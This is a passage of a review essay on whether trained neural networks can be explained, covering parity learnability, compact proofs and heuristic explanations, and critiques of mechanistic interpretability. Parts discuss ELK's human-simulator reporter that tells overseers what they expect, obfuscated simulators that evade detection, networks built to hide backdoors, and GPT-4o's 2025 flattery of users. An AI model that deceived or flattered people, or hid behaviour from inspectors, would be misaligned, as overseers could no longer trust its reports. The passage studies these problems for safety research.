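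Indirect evidence also supports this view. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained the same image network twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. It fitted the training images almost perfectly both times, so it was large enough to memorize them like a lookup table. Yet with the correct labels it also did well on new images. Supporters infer that training finds a short program if one fits the data, and something like a lookup table otherwise. They also point out that when networks with different layouts are trained separately on the same task, a linear map can often translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. This would be surprising if training picked arbitrarily among all the solutions that fit.

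The obvious objection is that most networks look disorganized inside. Complete explanations like the one for modular addition are rare. In language models, interpretability tools usually explain only a small part of the network, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Supporters reply that the tools may be working at the wrong level. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording used the methods of neuroscience to study the processor of an early games console, which certainly runs programs. The two researchers measured the activity of single transistors and disabled them to see which games stopped working. This revealed very little about how the processor runs a game. The same transistor can help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound, and no transistor corresponds to a variable or a subroutine. The parts of a network's program might likewise not coincide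 with single neurons, and then we should expect neurons to have several unrelated roles. The few networks that people can read were under unusual constraints, such as sparse connections in the vision network and a penalty on large weights in the addition network. Supporters think that these constraints made an existing program visible and that less constrained networks have programs too.

This reply weakens the objection by showing that a careful search can miss structure that exists, but it provides no evidence that the structure exists in networks. We know about the games processor's programs because people wrote them. Even if the reply is right, nobody could read a network's program written in an unknown instruction set until somebody worked out that instruction set.

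Supporters acknowledge that the hypothesis still lacks an exact formulation. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so the weights of one network can be changed gradually into those of another with no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. It is also unclear how training's small local steps could find short programs when every known systematic search takes exponential time.

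Of the three measures, the hypothesis is most directly about function complexity, which is also Solomonoff's standard of simplicity. It includes the further claim that the weights carry out something like a short program, but no claim about how long an explanation a person would need.

### The internal reader

A layer in the middle of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers must turn into an output. Training adjusts all the layers together until this works. The activations are therefore in a form that a neural network can use, so another network could presumably learn to use them too.

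Training may even favour codes that are easy to read. Every update changes every layer a little. If a layer used a fragile private code, each update would disrupt the layers that depend on it, and the parts of the network could hardly develop at the same time. Many training procedures also switch off random units at each step, which disrupts any code in which every digit matters. Transformers seem to reuse codes, as this would predict. When one of their layers promotes a particular next word, it represents that word by the same list of numbers that the network uses to read the word in. A network that only stored everything as compactly as possible would not need to do this.

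People on both sides argued their case in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. In early 2022 the center had held a contest for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the contest's standard example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, takes the predictor's activations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor knows, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone,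 and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

Some entrants proposed to recognise the simulator by its contents. A reporter that simulates a person must contain a model of a person, so its activations should help another network predict human behaviour, and training could penalise any reporter whose activations do. The Alignment Research Center rejected these proposals because training might then produce an obfuscated simulator. Its extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program in a way that hides which of several equivalent programs was the original. An obfuscated simulator would be useless to the other network, because unscrambling it could take more work than learning to predict people from scratch. The center argued that if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, an obfuscated simulator is also simpler and faster than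 a translator, so training would still favour it.

A reader objected to this last step because indistinguishability obfuscation appears to need enormous amounts of computation. According to figures the reader quoted, it took 23.5 minutes in 2017 to obfuscate a program that checks whether 32 bits are all 1, and the result filled 11.6 gigabytes. An obfuscated version of AES, a standard cipher, would fill 18 petabytes and take 272 years to run once. Another method would need about 10²⁷ years just to obfuscate a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. The reader doubted that anyone could improve on this enough for an obfuscated simulator to compete with a plain translator.

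One of the contest's organisers, to judge by the phrase "our methodology", replied that these overheads don't matter in the limit. If such obfuscation is possible at all, it should enlarge the program by only a constant factor, which depends on the level of security. The difference in complexity between the simulator and the translator has no such limit, so in some cases the obfuscated simulator would still be simpler. They added that it is already very hard to tell what a model does from its weights, even though nobody trained them to be hard to read. Training them to be incomprehensible could quickly make things much worse. On this account, the theory of obfuscation matters mainly because it shows that whoever does the hiding wins in the end, which fits the despair many people feel when they look at a giant weight matrix.

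The next comment accepted that this was enough for a contest in which a method had to work in every conceivable case, but held that the interpreter would win in practice. It argued that people find networks incomprehensible because of human limits, and that training shapes activations so that the rest of the network can process them. If one network can write a value and read it back, another can learn to do the same unless elaborate cryptography prevents it.

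The author who replied to this view agreed that gradient descent can learn to use the activations of an obfuscated reporter, and often relied on the assumption that "gradient descent can't obfuscate something from itself". But the contest proposals also need the step from an obfuscated simulator to a readable one to be simpler than the step from a simulator to a translator. Otherwise a training procedure that penalises readable simulators would still end up with an obfuscated one.

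The exchange ended there, and much of the remaining disagreement is about the kind of training. A penalty on readable simulators pushes training toward unreadable ones, but ordinary training has no such penalty. The center's counterexample is therefore weak evidence that ordinary networks are obfuscated. The reply about weight matrices is more relevant because it concerns networks that nobody tried to make unreadable.

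The internal reader also has a weakness, because later layers need to extract from the activations only what they use for the output. Suppose a layer stores information about a loan applicant's health, mixed with other information, and the later layers use the mixture only to estimate the risk of default. They can do this without being able to separate out the health information. Another network could copy the later layers and get the same estimate, but it could have learned that from the original's outputs. To answer a different question, it would have to learn a new way to read the activations, which may be easy or hard.

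This argument concerns the length of an explanation whose reader is a neural network instead of a human. Even if the argument is correct, the activations could remain meaningless to people. It also depends on the claim that training would not produce elaborate cryptography by itself, and the other two arguments are relevant to that claim.

### How much room different weights take up

Every possible setting of the weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training starts at a random point and moves until it reaches one where the loss is low. Low-loss points form regions of very different sizes, and training is more likely to end up in a large region than in a tiny one. If an obfuscated network works only when its weights have very precise values, its region is tiny.

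The sizes differ greatly because the tolerances of the weights multiply. Suppose each weight can lie between −1 and 1. A solution that requires each of 1,000 weights to fall within a particular quarter of that range fills 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the space. One that requires each to fall within a particular thousandth fills about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the more tolerant solution fills about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as much space. Weights that don't affect what the network computes don't reduce the volume.

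The size of a region also measures approximate weight complexity. Suppose Alice and Bob share a long list of random weight settings, and Alice sends Bob the position of the first one that lies in the region. If the region fills a fraction V of the space, she typically has to check about 1/V settings, so the position takes about −log₂ V bits. For a region that fills 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the space, that is about 2,000 bits. The volume argument therefore amounts to the claim that training favours weights that one can store in few bits with little loss of accuracy.

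The 32-bit check from the contest comments shows how strongly this would count against cryptographic obfuscation. Unobfuscated, the check needs only a single ReLU unit, because ReLU(x₁ + … + x₃₂ − 31) is 1 if all 32 bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. That takes 32 incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, or about 340 bits at a generous ten bits each. The obfuscated version takes up 11.6 gigabytes, or about 93 billion bits. Even if only one in a thousand of those bits had to be right, networks containing the obfuscated version would fill about 2⁻⁹³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the space, compared with 2⁻³⁴⁰ for networks containing the plain one.

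The comparison is incomplete because the same program has many obfuscated versions, each with its own region. If the obfuscator draws all its random choices from a 256-bit seed, there are at most 2²⁵⁶ versions, too few to matter here. An obfuscator that uses fresh random bits throughout could produce far more, so one would have to count them before comparing the totals.

The evidence that volume matters in real networks concerns simple functions rather than readable weights. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Scimeca and colleagues that simple functions occupy most of the region of weight space where the training loss is close to its minimum. But gradient descent follows the slope from its starting point rather than sampling points in proportion to volume, so it may end up in a small region nearby instead of a larger one that is harder to reach.

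The argument from volume has another limit, which is that cluttered settings of the weights take up far more volume than tidy ones. For example, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its 100 incoming weights have no effect. If we call the unit tidy when all of its incoming weights are within 0.01 of zero, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰ of the possible settings are tidy. Nearly all networks that compute a given function with spare capacity are therefore full of meaningless numbers. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights, counteracts this, and it helped to make the addition network readable. Without something like it, the argument from volume predicts networks that tolerate imprecise weights but are still messy.

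### What gradient descent can find

Gradient descent can only follow detectable improvements, so the slope provides no direction when a partial solution is no better than none. The standard example is parity. A secret rule selects some of the bits in a string, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the rule selects bits 1, 2 and 3, and a network has so far learned to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2. Its answer is right whenever bit 3 is 0 and wrong whenever bit 3 is 1. On random strings it is therefore right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. The same is true for longer rules, so a network that has found nine of ten selected bits does no better than one that has found none.

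More generally, the slope for each weight during training depends on the labels through something close to a correlation between the labels and a quantity the network computes from the input. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. If the quantity stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1. When there are many possible parities, its correlation with the correct one is almost always tiny.

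In Paren's experiments the rule selects half of d bits. For d = 20 there are 184,756 possible rules, so the typical correlation is at most 1/430. Estimating a correlation from a batch of 256 examples, the size Paren used, gives a random error of about 1/16, which is 27 times larger. Over many batches the errors average out and the signal can emerge. For d = 128 there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ rules, and the training procedure would need roughly that many examples to detect any signal.

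Parities are nevertheless simple functions, since specifying one of the 184,756 rules takes fewer than 18 bits. The examples also contain enough information to identify the rule. If the labels have no errors, each example gives an equation about which bits the rule selects, and a few more than 20 examples are usually enough to find the rule with ordinary algebra. The difficulty comes from the way gradient descent uses the examples.

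Paren trained small transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers, on such tasks. Each run lasted up to 10,000 training steps, and Paren averaged the results over at least five random starts. Both kinds of network had more difficulty learning parities as the number of bits grew. The transformers handled noise (labels that are wrong with a fixed probability) better, but had trouble with long parities even when those predicted the label perfectly and there was plenty of data. The MLPs learned long parities better and kept improving as the data grew, but were more easily misled by noise. The difference in layout may not explain the whole contrast, because the networks also differed in several other ways. For instance, the transformers had about 35 times as many weights.

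In one comparison, Paren got worse results after doubling the width of the transformer, doubling the number of steps to 20,000, and raising the number of training examples from 8,000 to 240,000. The smaller run went through each example 320 times, and the larger run only about 21 times. Accuracy on the training examples stayed low when there were many of them, so the network was learning too slowly rather than learning the wrong thing. When Paren raised the number of steps in proportion to the data, the network could learn longer parities, but the slowdown didn't disappear entirely.

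Similar failures occur without any labels. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce the statistics of a set of strings by predicting one part at a time, as language models do. Their data came from an error-correcting code in which every error trips two neighbouring checks on a grid, so the number of tripped checks is always even. When errors are rare, the tripped checks lie in close pairs, and a network can learn the pattern from nearby checks. On a 7 by 7 grid with an error rate above 0.109, the pairs overlapped so much that the network failed to learn that the total is even. This rule can be stated very briefly, but any group of checks smaller than the whole grid gives almost no evidence of it.

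Kumar and colleagues also worked out how the training signal disappears in a simplified case. The data consists of random strings of n bits with an even number of 1s. The model generates such strings but then flips each bit with probability r, and training has to bring r down to zero. The slope for r is roughly proportional to (1 − 2r)ⁿ. At r = 0.25, this is about 0.008 for 7 bits and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 49 bits. With 49 bits, the slope gives training almost no guidance unless r starts very close to zero.

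Networks can, however, learn a parity of only a few bits hidden among n, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n to the power of the number of selected bits. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, because the signal builds up before it shows in the loss. Parities also become learnable when some input bits are more often 1 than 0, or when the label depends a little on bit 1 alone, a little on bits 1 and 2 together, and so on, so that each bit found helps to reveal the next. Kumar and colleagues add that the theory behind these limits assumes large samples. With small batches, gradient descent can in principle imitate any efficient learning method, though the known ways of making it do so were constructed for that purpose.

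Cryptographic functions are at least as hard for gradient descent to learn as long parities, because cryptographers design them so that a partly correct guess at the key does no better than a random one. With a good cipher, a key that is right in 127 of its 128 bits decrypts a message to nonsense. Some functions are *pseudorandom*, which means that no efficient procedure can tell their outputs from random ones without the key. Gradient descent with a realistic amount of compute is an efficient procedure, so if it could learn from examples to predict such a function on new inputs, it would have broken the function. No one knows a fast method for learning long noisy parities either, and the 2020 construction of indistinguishability obfuscation relies on four assumptions, one of which is that a close relative of this problem is hard.

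A network could also compute an easy function in an encrypted way, with one layer that encrypts its results and a later one that decrypts them. Training would have to find both layers together, because the later layer receives noise and the loss goes up until the two match. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow towards such a network, and reaching one would not make the loss any lower than it would be without encryption. This is the best reason to believe that gradient descent can't obfuscate something from itself. The argument applies only to networks that training finds, not to weights that someone compiles from a scrambled program.

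Ordinary clutter, by contrast, can build up in small steps that each lower the loss or at least do no harm. A network gains a little accuracy with each odd training example it memorises. A neuron that already detects one thing can start contributing to a second task if this helps slightly more often than it hurts. Two imperfect methods for the same task can develop together, each correcting some of the other's errors, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to remove either. None of this requires training to find a rare arrangement of weights, and thousands of such steps could produce a network that is very hard for a person to follow.

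The learnability argument therefore concerns the function and the smaller functions that a network computes along the way, not function complexity as such. A parity over half of 128 bits takes only about 124 bits to specify, but ordinary training can't learn it. A table of 10,000 random answers takes far more bits, yet a network can easily memorise it one entry at a time.

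## The view that networks stay unreadable even when their function is simple

A network can be hard to read even if gradient descent can't encrypt anything. Most people who expect trained networks to stay unreadable think a useful account of a capable network would be too long for a person to follow. They don't claim that training hides anything. Some of their reasons depend on the network's function being complex, but others would apply even if it were simple.

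### A compact recipe with a complicated result

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do in a course. After training, the network has millions of weights, and anyone who has them can inspect every intermediate result. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody they know can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

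Lillicrap and Kording start from the claim that understanding has so far always required a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, although people have long tried to distil the game into instruction books. They think the rules for good play have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

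They then turn to the knowledge a network needs, which is a matter of function complexity. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a description of what an adult knows has to list them all. People also recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and appear to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a system with human-like abilities has no compact description. If so, no compact explanation would let a reader reproduce what the system does, because a complete explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the function.

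The argument works better for balloons than for Go. A short program could find the best move in any Go position by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer will ever finish this search, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so perfect play is a simple function. Even a trained Go network can be simple by this measure. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, so the rules, the training code and a seed for the random choices would be enough to describe it. Go is a good example of a simple function with no known readable explanation, meaning a short description that a person can use.

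The huge number of possible Go games doesn't explain this either. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and with enough heaps there are more possible games than in Go. Yet a perfect strategy takes only a sentence or two to state. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and always leaves an even number of 1s in each column.

A long description can also be readable. An encyclopedia is too long to compress into a page, but a reader can still look up balloons in it. If a network kept its facts about each topic together, in a form that people could find and read, a complete explanation of the network would be long, but most questions about it would have short answers.

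Lillicrap and Kording's last piece of evidence concerns approximate weight complexity. In distillation, researchers train a small network to imitate a large one. By 2019, this and related methods had reduced networks for ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories, to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but not readily to fewer. Lillicrap and Kording stress that nobody can understand the compressed networks in any meaningful sense. Attempts to make networks readable had failed even for recognizing handwritten digits, a much easier task.

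The compressed ImageNet networks have less than half as many weights as the addition network, whose explanation takes less than a page, so the number of weights can't be what makes them unreadable. There may be more to explain, since telling a thousand kinds of object apart takes more knowledge than addition. They may also have a short explanation in a vocabulary that nobody has found yet, as was true of the network that multiplies modulo 113 until someone labelled the numbers by their exponents.

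Lillicrap and Kording leave this possibility open. They imagine an intermediate language in which programmers could write a good image recogniser without training it. They also suggest that someone might prove such an understanding impossible, or that only a more intelligent AI could achieve it. For now, they recommend studying the layout, the loss and the learning rule, because those are short enough to understand and help people build other networks. Studying them is of little help, however, in predicting what an existing image recogniser will do with an unusual photograph.

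### Terabytes and paragraphs

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare the size of the largest models with the size of an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory. The models' weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, so the weights are more than a billion times larger. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if so short an explanation could capture what a model does, people could probably make the model far smaller and would not have needed such a large one.

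This reasoning is partly right for the addition network, which has a short explanation and can be replaced by a network with 230 weights instead of 226,560. But the existence of a smaller replacement doesn't make the explanation any less correct. Training used far more weights than the function needs, so the size of the file was a poor guide to how much there was to explain. Nobody has found a comparably small replacement for a large language model, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that no paragraph could reproduce one. But a paragraph is a very strict limit, since people regularly work with manuals that run to hundreds of pages.

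Their point about exceptions doesn't depend on that limit. Any account much shorter than the network keeps the general pattern and leaves out the many unusual cases, which are often where a model does harm. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record:

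- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. They barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of BERT, a language model. The pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences.
- In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handle one particular task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
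- Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activity as a small number of active features. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and in March 2025 DeepMind researchers gave them lower priority.

These failures count against particular methods and against hopes of quick success. They don't show that no readable explanation exists.

Some replies concern the level at which to look for an explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare mechanistic interpretability to forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule, and call the approach reductionist. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject this criticism. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts are mechanistic. Researchers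 can likewise look for mechanisms made up of large parts of a network, without starting from single neurons. But such an account is short because it leaves out detail, so the problem of exceptions remains.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to start from the higher level. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Their comparison with the weather suggests that such patterns could allow good predictions about networks, just as temperature and pressure let us predict the behaviour of a gas without tracking single molecules. Lillicrap and Kording are more pessimistic, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and keep traces of everything since birth. The weights of a trained network seem more like brain cells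 than atoms. If so, a description with only a few quantities will be useful for some purposes but will not reproduce most of what the network does.

Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers another critic's version of the argument from size by comparing a network to a bridge. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by treating it as rods and joints, because the crystals in the steel affect the structure only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. The large-scale behaviour of a network may depend on its small details in a similarly limited way. Deception would then be a large-scale behaviour, and an inspector could look for it among the handful of such behaviours active at each word, without understanding every neuron. Vaintrob thinks this account is at most 50% likely to be right, and agrees that complete understanding at the level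 of neurons is neither likely nor desirable. A crack too small to appear in the engineer's model can grow until the bridge fails, and a rare but harmful exception in a network could be just as easy to miss.

Other researchers emphasise how accessible networks are. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), an essay from a company that develops interpretability tools, points out that biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements, whereas neural network researchers can record any value inside a network and repeat any experiment. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the claim that faithful explanations become useless as systems grow by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because people designed and built them.

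Full access makes an explanation easier to find and test, but can't make it shorter. Lillicrap and Kording assumed full access and still expected networks to remain hard to understand. Researchers' findings are better evidence than access itself that networks can be understood. Goodfire mentions, for example, that language models represent numbers along helices and add them by rotation, much as the addition network does with its circles. Potts concedes, however, that safety gains have so far come mostly from testing behaviour. When GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its weights or activations helped to find the cause.

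Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends the goal of full understanding and offers evidence that explanations are getting shorter. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model, and their explanation left out the MLP layers. Gao and colleagues have since trained models with sparse connections, in which circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons account for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. A person can often understand one of these circuits in a day. But these are new models trained to be readable, and a random neuron from one of them is usually much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits.

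The first comment under Gao's essay argues that even a large collection of circuits would not provide full understanding. The world is very detailed, a capable model absorbs much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it. Even a person who answered one question at a time and could look up whatever was relevant would need all the detail to be certain of an answer, because they would have to rule out that some other part of the network changes it. The commenter had hoped for answers that were much more reliable than those from simpler methods, if not certain, but became less optimistic because networks contain parts that take over when researchers disable others, and parts that work against the rest.

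This objection applies even when the function is simple. For the addition network, anyone can settle such questions by running all 12,769 input pairs. A network with 128 yes/no inputs has too many combinations to run, so its reader needs an argument that covers the whole network. That argument may be long even if the function has a short description.

Others hope that the important part of a network's behaviour is the readable part. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a conjecture of this kind the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the conjecture to design a method that compresses a network, keeps only its most important behaviour, and assigns shorter codes to parts that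 match human concepts. The shorter codes make the method favour readable descriptions, but they don't guarantee that a short readable description exists. The conjecture also doesn't help with rare exceptions unless they count as important.

Some interpretability researchers have given up on complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who led the original work on the addition network, now runs a team at Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he describes the team's move from reverse-engineering whole models to methods it can test on concrete safety-related tasks. Eighteen months after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists incomplete explanations and poor scaling to large models among the field's open problems.

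### Networks that someone designs to hide something

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that it is possible to build networks whose weights hide a property from every efficient inspector, so careful reading of the weights can't always succeed. But Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* reports that the proof for inspectors who can see all the weights covers only certain simple networks. It was an open question whether the proof extends to deep networks in which training adjusts every weight.

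Even a proof for deep networks would concern networks that someone had deliberately tampered with, and would not show how often, if ever, ordinary training produces such weights. Vaintrob accepts that almost any kind of AI system could in principle hide deception completely, but compares AI systems to ordinary software. No method can verify every possible program, yet programmers do verify large pieces of real code, including parts of operating systems. Real programs are a special subset of all possible programs, and Vaintrob expects the same of networks that learn from data. Encrypted networks are difficult to reach by gradient descent, which supports this expectation, but Vaintrob admits that the idea that learned algorithms are "not-maximally-cryptographic" is vague.

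### What names contribute

Models built from logic, probabilities or diagrams of cause and effect have named parts, unlike networks, but John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that their readability is largely an illusion. If he is right, using such models instead of networks would do little to make systems easier to read.

The post's main example comes from Judea Pearl, who studies causal reasoning. In this example, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. If each of the five variables has two possible values, eleven probabilities specify the whole model. The model looks easy to understand, but its calculations never use the variables' names. The same diagram could represent the season affecting room temperature and exercise,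 both of which affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's productivity. If random strings replace the names, the model works exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

Wentworth's example has only eleven numbers, so neither the weights nor the function can explain why it is hard to understand. The reader lacks a dictionary that connects the symbols with things in the world. That dictionary is part of the explanation, so the difficulty in this example lies in explanation length. The dictionary needs an entry for each variable, whether there are five or a billion, unless some regularity allows one entry to cover many. Each entry may also be wrong. A variable named "tree" may respond to anything tall and green, and checking this takes the same work as it would for an unnamed neuron. Wentworth therefore sees some advantage in neural networks, because nobody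 mistakes their parts for things they already understand.

Even naming its parts correctly doesn't make a large model understandable. A regression model multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. A person can see how four inputs combine, but no one can take in the combined effect of 50,000, even though each number still has the same clear meaning. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) accounts for this difference by requiring an explanation of both the parts and how they combine. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* applies a similar idea to language models, and asks whether any other kind of model would be easier to read if it learned from all human text and predicted it as well as GPT-4.

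A later review under Wentworth's post agrees with its argument but calls its title too strong. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unnamed parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is clearly easier to interpret. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, probably nobody can interpret either. The reviewer would have preferred a title to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable too.

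Someone who works on probabilistic programming, in which models are programs that make random choices, objected in the comments that readability depends on structure as well as names. A program that describes how a pen draws a letter, or that represents a series of measurements as a trend plus a repeating cycle, consists of pieces that people chose because they make sense, so readers can follow how the pieces fit together even if the names are unhelpful. Another commenter accepted this for small models but doubted that it would hold for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated and include everything from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for solving equations.

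The first commenter replied that large readable models already exist, and named the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for rendering images and a simulator of epidemics. These may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people designed and built them, and kept improving them as their understanding grew. Here the reader is a team, so the explanation can be much longer than any one member could remember. A programmer who works on collisions needs to know the collision code in detail, but only needs to know what the lighting code does, not how.

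This reply shows that size alone doesn't make a system unreadable. However, programmers divide a game engine into parts so that they can work on one without understanding the rest, and that reason for keeping parts separate doesn't apply when a network is trained. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that neural networks don't fit this kind of layered description. The designers of the games-console processor understood it because they had the plan, while Jonas and Kording studied it without one. A team that wants to read a trained network has no plan either, and doesn't know whether one exists.

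## The view that an explanation need not be readable by people

A team can divide up the work of reading a network, but each member still has to understand a part of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) drops this requirement. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), neural networks generally contain mathematical structures far too complex for a person to understand fully. ARC therefore wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can read. Such an explanation could be as long as the network's weights and just as hard for a person to understand.

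ARC needs a way to tell an explanation from any other long file without relying on a reader's impression. It tests how well an algorithm that has the explanation can estimate something about the network's behaviour, usually its accuracy. The estimate must be *mechanistic*, meaning that it follows from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs. Suppose a network takes 100 yes/no inputs, and the explanation suggests an average output of 0. The algorithm tries 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate corrects only the 100 cases it has checked, so it comes to 100/2¹⁰⁰ unless the explanation gives a reason to expect 1 elsewhere too. In June 2026 a researcher at ARC conceded that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's usual rule of thumb is never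 to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

### The cost of checking a proof

The strictest way to deduce a network's accuracy is by proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then wrote programs that use a network's weights to compute a minimum for its accuracy, and gave a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can't be lower. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program needs. The length of an explanation is then the amount of computation needed to check it, and a computer does the checking.

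| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ (1 billion) |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (16,000) |
| Use all of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,000) |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour in full. The explanation itself is short. Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually wins. The 34-million-step proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a network is correct on every simplified list, which has at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the lists that mix them, so nobody needs to run those. The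 shortest proof also uses the fact that attention grows steadily with the size of the number. It groups many lists together and checks only the worst case that the group could contain.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, however someone arrived at it. The account in this case came from people who had read the networks in the ordinary way, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs brought no qualitatively new insights.

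Proofs can also expose gaps in an explanation that people find convincing. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for such networks, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either description. Using their own account, which draws on both, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times faster than running all 14,400 pairs. Another case is the addition network, where Yip and colleagues shortened the explanation of the neurons by the same standard.

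The fall from 95% to 70% shows the weakness of proofs, which must allow for the worst way small errors could combine. In the transformers that pick the largest number, the table of attention strengths is a product of several matrices, and one pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the table with that one pattern causes little error. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors reinforce each other gives a limit on the total error that is orders of magnitude too high, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

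### Surprise accounting

ARC supported this work but doesn't expect proofs to be feasible for large networks, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it because nothing about π seems to favour any digit. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes using this kind of reasoning on networks. A heuristic explanation assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relation, and can then be revised. For Gross and colleagues' transformers, such an explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the minimums established by the proofs, but without a guarantee.

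Without a guarantee, there has to be another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which adds two quantities measured in bits. An event that had one chance in 2ᵏ of happening carries k bits of surprise. The first quantity is the surprise in the explanation, or how many things had to turn out a certain way for it to apply. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation.

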